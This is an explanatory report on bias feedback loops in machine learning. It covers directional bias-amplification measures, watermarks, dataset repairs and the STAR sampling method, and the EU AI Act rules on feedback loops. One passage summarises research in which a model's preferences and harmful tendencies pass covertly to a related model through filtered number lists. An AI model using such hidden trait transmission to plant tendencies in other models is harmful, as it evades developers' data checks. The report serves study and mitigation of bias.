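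Researchers have used Perspective API, a widely deployed tool with a known bias against some dialects, to filter and label training data. To measure whether this bias passes into models trained on that data, someone would still have to train the same model with and without the tool's filtering and labels, then compare how the two versions treat those dialects.

A small public dataset would be easier and cheaper to study. In UTKFace, for example, the DEX algorithm estimated the labels before a person checked them. A researcher could collect fresh labels for the same 20,000 faces from people who hadn't seen the estimates, then train one set of classifiers on each set of labels. Comparing the classifiers would show the effect of DEX's labels, including any influence they had on the checker. It wouldn't show how much recycled output affects a commercial model trained on billions of examples.

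### Five ways to measure a tagger

Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Katzman and colleagues group existing measures of fairness in image tagging into five families, and each family can be used to look for any of the four harms they describe.

| Family | What it checks | Possible sign of stereotyping | Possible sign of reification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether certain tags, pictures or pairings occur at all | The tag list includes "girly" | The tag list includes races |
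| Distribution | Whether different groups get different mixes of tags | Men get more tags about professions | Gender tags vary with hair length |
| Performance | Whether tags are equally accurate for different groups | "Doctor" is more accurate for men | Gender tags appear perfectly accurate |
| Perturbation | Whether changing one thing in a picture changes its tags | Similar portraits of male and female politicians get different tags | Altering someone's appearance changes their gender tag |
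| Internals | What information the model uses | The model focuses on a truck when it wrongly answers "man" | The model encodes gender although nobody asked it to tag gender |

A gap in accuracy could therefore point to several harms. If the tag "doctor" is less accurate for women, the image tagger stereotypes them. If the tag "human" is less accurate for Black people, it demeans them. If the tagger recognises household objects less well in pictures from poorer countries, it erases the people who live there. Katzman and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several measures and state which harm they mean to measure.

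The families also differ in how easily an auditor can apply them to a loop. Incidence and distribution measures work on both datasets and model outputs, so an auditor can track the same measure through every round. Performance measures need correct labels, which the loop may have corrupted. Perturbation tests need access to the model, and internals tests usually need its parameters, which many companies don't release.

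### Which way the bias runs

One kind of distribution measure compares a model's output with its training data. Zhao and colleagues used this comparison and found that a model exaggerated the share of women among people cooking. Wang and Russakovsky identified three weaknesses in that approach and proposed a replacement.

The older measure mostly did not account for negative associations, such as a tag that rarely occurs with a group, or for how common each group was overall. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, men made up about 71 per cent of all the people but only 56 per cent of those pictured with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The older measure classed ovens as associated with men because most of the people pictured with them were men. When a model exaggerated the association with women, the measure therefore recorded a fall in bias.

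The third weakness is that the measure couldn't distinguish a model that guesses the object from the person's gender from one that guesses the gender from the object. The replacement, directional bias amplification, separates them. For groups a and tags t, it is

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A| · |T|)) · Σ s(a, t) · Δ(a, t),

where |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tags. The sign s(a, t) is +1 if the group and the tag occur together in the training data more often than chance would predict, meaning that P(a, t) > P(a) · P(t), and −1 otherwise. The change Δ has two versions. With a hat marking the model's predictions, they are

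Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a), when the group affects the predicted tag, and

Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t), when the tag affects the predicted group.

Suppose a set of hospital photographs shows 100 women, 70 of whom are nurses, and 100 men, 30 of whom are nurses. A model tags 80 of the women and 25 of the men "nurse". The tag is positively associated with women and negatively associated with men, so the 10-point increase for women and the 5-point decrease for men both count as amplification. The average of the two is 7.5 points.

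Measurements in the two directions can give opposite results. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 70 per cent of the people pictured with keyboards were men, compared with 83 per cent in the model's predictions. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, at 0.20 per cent compared with a true rate of 0.32 per cent. But when a picture did contain a keyboard, the model labelled the person a man 78 per cent of the time. The fault lay in the gender prediction, which a developer could simply remove.

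In another test, Wang and Russakovsky trained models on COCO pictures with the people partly or fully masked. As more of the people was hidden, the directional measure showed that gender had less influence on the predicted objects, as one would hope, while the objects had more influence on the predicted gender, since the models had little else to go on. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which on its own would seem to suggest that hiding gender makes bias worse.

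### What the score leaves out

Measuring directional amplification requires assuming that the comparison labels are correct. Wang and Russakovsky also found close to zero amplification in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, even though it wrongly flagged members of one racial group much more often than members of another. The program was reproducing the pattern in its data, which came from arrest records.

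In a loop, the reference labels can drift along with the model. If each model exaggerates a stereotype by 2 points compared with its own training data, an auditor who makes that comparison each round will report 2 points every time. But after five rounds of training only on the previous model's labels, the total drift from the original human data would be 10 points. To measure that total, the auditor needs a fixed set of human labels that is never used for training.

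Choosing the reference can be difficult even without a loop. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for various occupations and compared the same answers with several references. Amplification was 0.137 against equal numbers of "he" and "she", 0.037 against English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics.

The formula can also miss bias that a model adds to a balanced dataset. If women and men are equally likely to be nurses in the data, neither group has a positive association with the tag, so both signs are −1. A model that then tags 10 points more women and 10 points fewer men as nurses scores −10 for women and +10 for men, which cancel to zero. This matters because developers often balance data to reduce bias. To address this problem, *DPA* (2024) proposes a measure based on how well one can predict the group from the tag, or the tag from the group.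 *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) develops a directional measure for full captions. It also cites evidence that an earlier caption measure, LIC, can give inconsistent results depending on which program converts the sentences into numbers.

A high bias score doesn't necessarily mean that people will see a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States about gender stereotypes for the 80 kinds of object in COCO. For each of 13 objects, more than half of the respondents reported a stereotype, such as linking handbags and ovens to women. Nobody linked keyboards to either gender, although researchers had treated a model's bias about keyboards as a stereotype.

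The same team then showed people search results with errors that reinforced a stereotype, broke one or did neither. Errors that reinforced a stereotype upset people more, especially women, but had little immediate effect on their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. For clothing and cosmetics, however, men were more upset by errors that broke the stereotype, such as wrongly identifying cosmetics in a picture of a man. An auditor who weighted errors only by how much they upset people would therefore sometimes treat errors that break a stereotype as worse than errors that reinforce one.

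### Why reification is harder to score

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers can't observe representational harms directly and have to infer them from something they can count. The team compared four descriptions of the same pictures: labels from people, labels from a vision model, captions from people, and captions from VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time. If a fault appears in VinVL's captions but not in the vision model's labels, the cause must be the language model or the human captions it learned from.

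The results were uncertain even for harms that seem easy to count. About 65 per cent of VinVL's 17,360 COCO captions contained at least one apparent error that might reflect a stereotype, but the researchers treat this as an upper limit because many of the errors came from poor human labels or ambiguous words. The number of captions with demeaning words ranged from 0 to 977, depending on which meanings of a word the researchers counted. Their best estimate was 0, compared with 58 for the human captions.

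Comparing descriptions works less well for reification because all four kinds can share the same assumption. If an annotator labels someone "female" from their appearance and VinVL writes "a woman", the two descriptions agree, so comparing them reveals no error. A ratio tracked over time has the same problem, since it can stay flat while every model in a chain sorts everyone into two genders.

This may be one reason researchers have studied reification less. In a table of earlier work on representational harms, Chien and Danks (2024) list 17 references for stereotyping and seven for reification. All seven are about image captioning, cropping or tagging.

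An auditor can still count some warning signs, such as how often a system names a person's gender when the task doesn't require it, or how often it answers "unclear". These counts don't measure whether a tagger makes its users think of gender as more fixed. To find that out, researchers would have to ask users, before and after they use the tagger, how much they think a face reveals about gender, and compare their answers with those of people who used a tagger without gender tags.

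## Ways to interrupt the loop, and what the law requires

A developer can try to break a data feedback loop by marking a model's outputs as it produces them, selecting data for the next dataset more carefully, or changing how the next model learns. Adding fresh human data and keeping the original data also help, but a developer who relies on them still doesn't know which items came from a machine.

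### Watermarks and records of origin

*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes a way for Google to recognise its own translations when a crawler collects them from the web. A translation system ranks many candidate translations of a sentence, and the best few are often about equally good. The researchers had the system favour candidates whose hash, a random-looking but repeatable string of 0s and 1s computed from the text, contained more 1s than usual. One sentence is weak evidence, but a large collection with too many 1s probably came from Google's system.

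Some watermarks for chatbots apply a similar idea to each token. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues use the previous token to decide which tokens count as "green", and make the model somewhat more likely to choose a green one. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a human text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. A detector counts the actual number, g, and computes

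z = (g − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ)),

which is the distance from the expected number in standard deviations.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green. If a 200-token text has 140 green tokens, z is 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. If a ten-token caption has seven, z is only 1.3, and about 17 per cent of human captions would have at least that many. A one-word tag such as "nurse" is either green or not, and that doesn't show whether a person or a model chose it. Watermarks can therefore identify long generated texts, but not the individual labels that mattered in the case of the doctor's photograph.

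Translating a text also weakens its watermark, because translation replaces the words and the number of green tokens falls back towards chance. A developer can look for another company's watermark only with that company's detector. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

For a tag, the practical alternative is a record of where it came from. Wyllie and colleagues suggest borrowing archivists' written standards for describing the origin of material, though they didn't test the idea. A photo site could record that its tagger suggested "nurse" and that the user accepted the suggestion, and a crawler could copy this record along with the tag. This would fail wherever someone dropped the record or filled it in wrongly, as a paid annotator who secretly used a chatbot would. The record also wouldn't show whether the user had looked at the tag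 before accepting it.

### Removing stereotypes or adding their opposites

Developers can also edit the dataset. Kattamuri and colleagues tested this in their experiment with Gemma, in which the model repeatedly wrote new instructions from old ones. One version filtered out strongly stereotyped instructions, identified by their pairings of pronouns and jobs. Another added a gender-swapped copy of each gendered instruction, so that "male nurse" and "female engineer" appeared too. A third added neutral instructions instead, to check whether a larger dataset alone made a difference.

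They then trained a simple classifier to predict from an instruction's embedding whether the instruction was associated with men or women. The bias score was the absolute difference between the classifier's probabilities for the two answers.

| Treatment | Low initial bias | Medium | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
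| Gender-swapped partners | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Neutral instructions added | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

The filter cut the score by 43 per cent when the initial bias was low, doubled it when the bias was medium and made no difference when it was high. Kattamuri and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed useful examples and made the data less varied. Uneven removal could have the same effect. If a dataset has 50 stereotyped instructions about male engineers and 50 about female nurses, and the filter removes 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second, 40 about men and 20 about women remain.

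Gender swapping did much better. It cut the mean score by 91 per cent, although that figure depends mostly on the low-bias condition, where there was most to remove. The reductions in the three conditions were 99, 94 and 32 per cent, which average 75. The 32 per cent reduction was a fall of only 0.018, and adding neutral instructions changed the score by more than that in the same condition.

The measure also has a problem. Without any treatment, the score was highest for the instructions that began with the least bias and lowest for those that began with the most. This pattern would make sense if the score mainly reflected whether the whole set leaned towards one gender. A set in which every nurse was a woman and every engineer a man could then score close to zero, as long as nurses and engineers were equally common. Gender swapping balances the numbers of women and men by design, so a low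 score was almost guaranteed.

The swapped sets looked more biased than the untreated ones on the embedding measure, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kattamuri and colleagues see it as a paradox that the texts form two more distinct clusters while the classifier behaves more fairly. A more cautious conclusion is that swapping balances the number of men and women in each job without necessarily changing how the text describes them. It does nothing for non-binary people. The phrase "male nurse" also implies that a man in the job is an exception.

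Filtering is also harder if a model's tendencies can pass through data that seem unrelated to them, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. A copy of the original model trained on these lists also came to prefer owls. The effect didn't appear when the two models started from different base models, so the lists probably contained patterns that only a closely related model would pick up.

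The experiments tested preferences for animals and trees and a general tendency to give harmful answers, not stereotypes about social groups. But developers often build successive versions from the same base model, and no reader or keyword filter would find anything wrong with a list of numbers. With a record of which model wrote the data, a developer would at least know when the risk was present.

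Even a perfect filter has limited effect if a developer uses it only once. In the simple formula for stereotypes that drift towards a model's own level, cleaning the data changes where the stereotypes start but not the level they drift towards. If the data has a weight of 0.8 in each model, only about 11 per cent of the improvement remains after ten rounds. Kattamuri and colleagues also conclude that developers need to change both a model's first examples and the level it drifts towards.

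### Making a model behave like a sampler

In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with GPT-2, beam search filled the completions with quotation marks. They tried to change the model's behaviour by training each model for five times as many passes over the data, so that it nearly memorised its examples and behaved more like a sampler.

This cut the final number of quotation marks per completion from 5.7 to 0.8, close to the 0.6 from nucleus sampling. The final model was only 1.4 times as repetitive as the first overfitted one, whereas ordinary beam search had more than doubled the number of quotation marks.

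The model became much worse at predicting unseen text, with perplexity rising from 32 to 599. This is roughly the difference between choosing the next token from 32 equally likely options and choosing it from 599. On its training text, the loss fell from 3.5 to 0.4, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 33 to 1.5. A model that has memorised its training text this closely is also more likely to repeat private details from it.

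Overfitting is useful mainly as evidence that sampling-like behaviour stabilises the loop. A developer who can use nucleus sampling gets most of the benefit without damaging the model.

A less drastic choice is how much of the accumulated data to train on. In the experiment with pictures of dogs, Taori and Hashimoto also tried training each new model on a random sample no larger than the first dataset. The bias grew more than when they used all the data, probably because the models no longer became better calibrated as the dataset grew. This matters because Vu and colleagues consider a fixed-size sample the most realistic policy.

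### Sampling towards a chosen mix

The remedies so far try to stop a model from adding bias. Wyllie and colleagues also tried to correct imbalances already in the data. Their method, STAR, controls which examples go into each training batch, the small set a model learns from at one step.

STAR draws more examples than the batch needs, sorts them by social group and label, and takes an equal number from each combination where possible. If a combination has too few examples, STAR fills the remaining places at random from the unused examples. The number of extra examples drawn is called the "reparation budget" and represents the resources needed to find them. In most of the experiments, it was 25 per cent of the batch size.

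Suppose a batch has 100 places and STAR draws 125 examples. Four combinations of group and label supply 50, 37, 25 and 13 of them, and each has a quota of 25. STAR takes 25 from each of the first three and all 13 from the last, then fills the other 12 places at random from the leftover examples. The batch ends up with roughly 33, 29, 25 and 13. The smallest combination has risen from about 10 to 13 per cent, and a later model that reproduced this mix would give STAR more examples of that combination to draw from.

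When only labels passed from one classifier to the next, STAR reduced unfairness for coloured handwritten digits and coloured house numbers, where colour stood in for a social group, and for CelebA's celebrity faces. It didn't reduce unfairness for FairFace, because the first generator had produced too few recognisable faces of people who weren't white for STAR to select from.

When the pictures also came from a chain of generators, using STAR to train the generators kept the groups and labels better balanced on all four datasets. Fairness still got worse by two measures on the house-number dataset, and accuracy fell on some datasets. Using STAR only for the classifiers gave inconsistent results. In the chain of classifiers, STAR made much less difference when half the training data were real.

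The choice of fairness measure also matters. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives each group the favourable answer. Equalised odds compares error rates, using the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates. For the handwritten digits, the gap in favourable answers kept shrinking, but the gap in errors grew after the fifteenth generation.

A lending example shows why this can happen. Suppose a lender approved 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would have no gap in error rates, but its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. A model that approved half of each group would have equal approval rates, but it would reject at least a sixth of the A applicants the lender had approved and approve at least a sixth of the B applicants the lender had rejected. These changes would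 count as errors, even though some of them would correct discrimination if the lender's decisions had been discriminatory.

STAR can also harm the groups it is meant to help. It selects their examples more often, so those examples may pass through more generations and collect more wrong labels. It also requires a group label for each person, and in these experiments those labels were other models' guesses, treated as fact. Wyllie and colleagues partly blame bias in those models for the large disparities between races that remained on FairFace.

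### Algorithmic reparation and the choice of target

STAR is a partial simulation of algorithmic reparation, which Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. They argue that developers should use machine learning to make up for past discrimination, not just to treat groups equally from now on. This can mean giving more to the groups that have lost the most, with particular attention to people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. Wyllie and colleagues say that a developer working on predictive policing might give less weight to the records of communities that police have watched too closely, require stronger evidence before making a harmful prediction, or remove the system altogether.

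One objection is that someone must choose the mix to aim for. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas, but acknowledge that no distribution is a neutral standard for the best mix of groups for a task. They therefore describe their results as changes in fairness scores and don't claim to have achieved justice. If 40 per cent of a country's surgeons are women, a developer could aim for 40 per cent women in a dataset of surgeons to match the profession as it is, or 50 per cent to train a model equally on recognising men and women.

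Supporters of reparation can reply that leaving the data alone is also a choice, because the developer accepts whatever mix earlier decisions, crawlers and models produced. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the untouched data are neutral, but it doesn't show that equal quotas are better than another target.

The choice is easier if a developer wants only to stop the loop from adding bias, because the original human data can serve as the target. Correcting the human data requires a reason specific to the task, and the people the system affects should have a say in it. Reparation also needs more than a sampling method, and Wyllie and colleagues say it would involve legal, economic and social change.

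### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires certain systems to be designed to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or to reduce it "as far as possible". It also requires measures to deal with any loops that remain.

The duty falls on the provider. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the original text, defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers outside the Union are also covered if people use their system's output in the Union. Systems made only for scientific research are exempt.

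Article 15(4) applies only if a system is high-risk and also continues to learn after release. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis in a working-paper series from Stanford and Vienna, lists eight high-risk areas of use:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
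- justice and democratic processes

Some products that already need safety checks, and some of their safety components, are also high-risk. A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

Tagging a woman in scrubs as a nurse would probably not make the photo site's tagger high-risk. A tool that sorted faces by race or gender might be high-risk, because the Act defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The rule would not cover most text and image generators unless someone used them in a high-risk area.

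The second condition, that a model keeps learning after release, excludes many ordinary loops. Article 15(4) applies to a lender's high-risk model that updates itself every month from new repayment records. Read literally, it may not apply if the lender instead keeps each model fixed for a year and then trains a replacement on the same kind of records, even though each model's predictions affect the next model's data in the same way. Most of the loops that researchers have studied are of this second kind, in which a developer trains a new model each round.

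Deman opens with an example of the kind of system that could meet both conditions. In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system to detect errors and fraud in childcare benefit applications. It used nationality as a risk factor. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Deman doesn't say that the system learned from its own accusations, but a benefits system that did would likely fall under Article 15(4).

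### Duties on data, oversight and marking

Article 10, on data governance, fills part of the gap. It covers high-risk systems trained on data, whether or not they learn after release. Providers must track how they collected the data and where it came from. They must also look for biases likely to affect people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any they find. The lender that trains a replacement each year would therefore still have to check for a loop.

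Deman points out that the Act doesn't define "bias" or explain when a dataset is "sufficiently representative". The phrase "as far as possible" in Article 15(4) is similarly vague, and no court has yet interpreted it. Deman also argues that no provision covers bias that emerges when several AI systems interact. This is a gap for systems that influence each other while in use, but it may matter less when one model trains on another's outputs, because Article 10 requires a provider to examine the data regardless of which model produced them.

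Other duties concern the people who use a system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on that output. This tendency can be strong: Deman cites a study of 30 physicians in which incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85 to 42 per cent among fellows and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other physicians. A human check may therefore do little to stop a wrong label from entering a record.

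Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. The explanation could help a borrower discover that a model had rated them as high risk, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that earlier versions of the model had contributed to the higher default rate among people like them.

Developers often need sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find bias, but data-protection law restricts it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets more developers and users of AI systems process such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, it specifically mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The photo site's owner could perhaps rely on this to check its tagger for a loop, but the regulation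 states that it creates no obligation to do so.

The permission has strict conditions. Developers must, for example, delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Writing about an earlier version of this rule, Deman notes that it is hard to say when bias has been corrected if monitoring never stops. This problem is especially difficult in a feedback loop, because measuring drift over many generations requires keeping the same human reference labels.

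Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Unlike Article 15(4), it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The marks could make generated text and images easier to keep out of later datasets, but the provision doesn't require dataset builders to look for them. It would also do little to help identify a generated tag that someone copied without its record of origin.

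### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but left the text of Article 15 unchanged. Providers of older generators received only four extra months to start marking their output.

| Duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Marking generated content | Those released on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content | Those already on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |
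| High-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 15 | Those in the eight areas of use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 15 | Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty therefore applied in full from the start of December 2026, while the rule on feedback loops won't apply for at least another year. The law firm Cobalt notes that official guidelines cover the transparency duties and a voluntary code of practice covers marking.

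Older high-risk systems get a further exemption. If a system is already on the market or in service when the duties begin, the duties apply only after its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's introduction, new units of an existing model can also be exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

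This exemption fits badly with a rule about systems that keep learning. A bank could put a lending model into service in November 2027 and let it update itself for years from the defaults that its own interest rates helped to cause. Although the model's parameters would change every month, Article 15(4) might never apply to it unless regulators or courts decide that such learning is itself a significant change in design.
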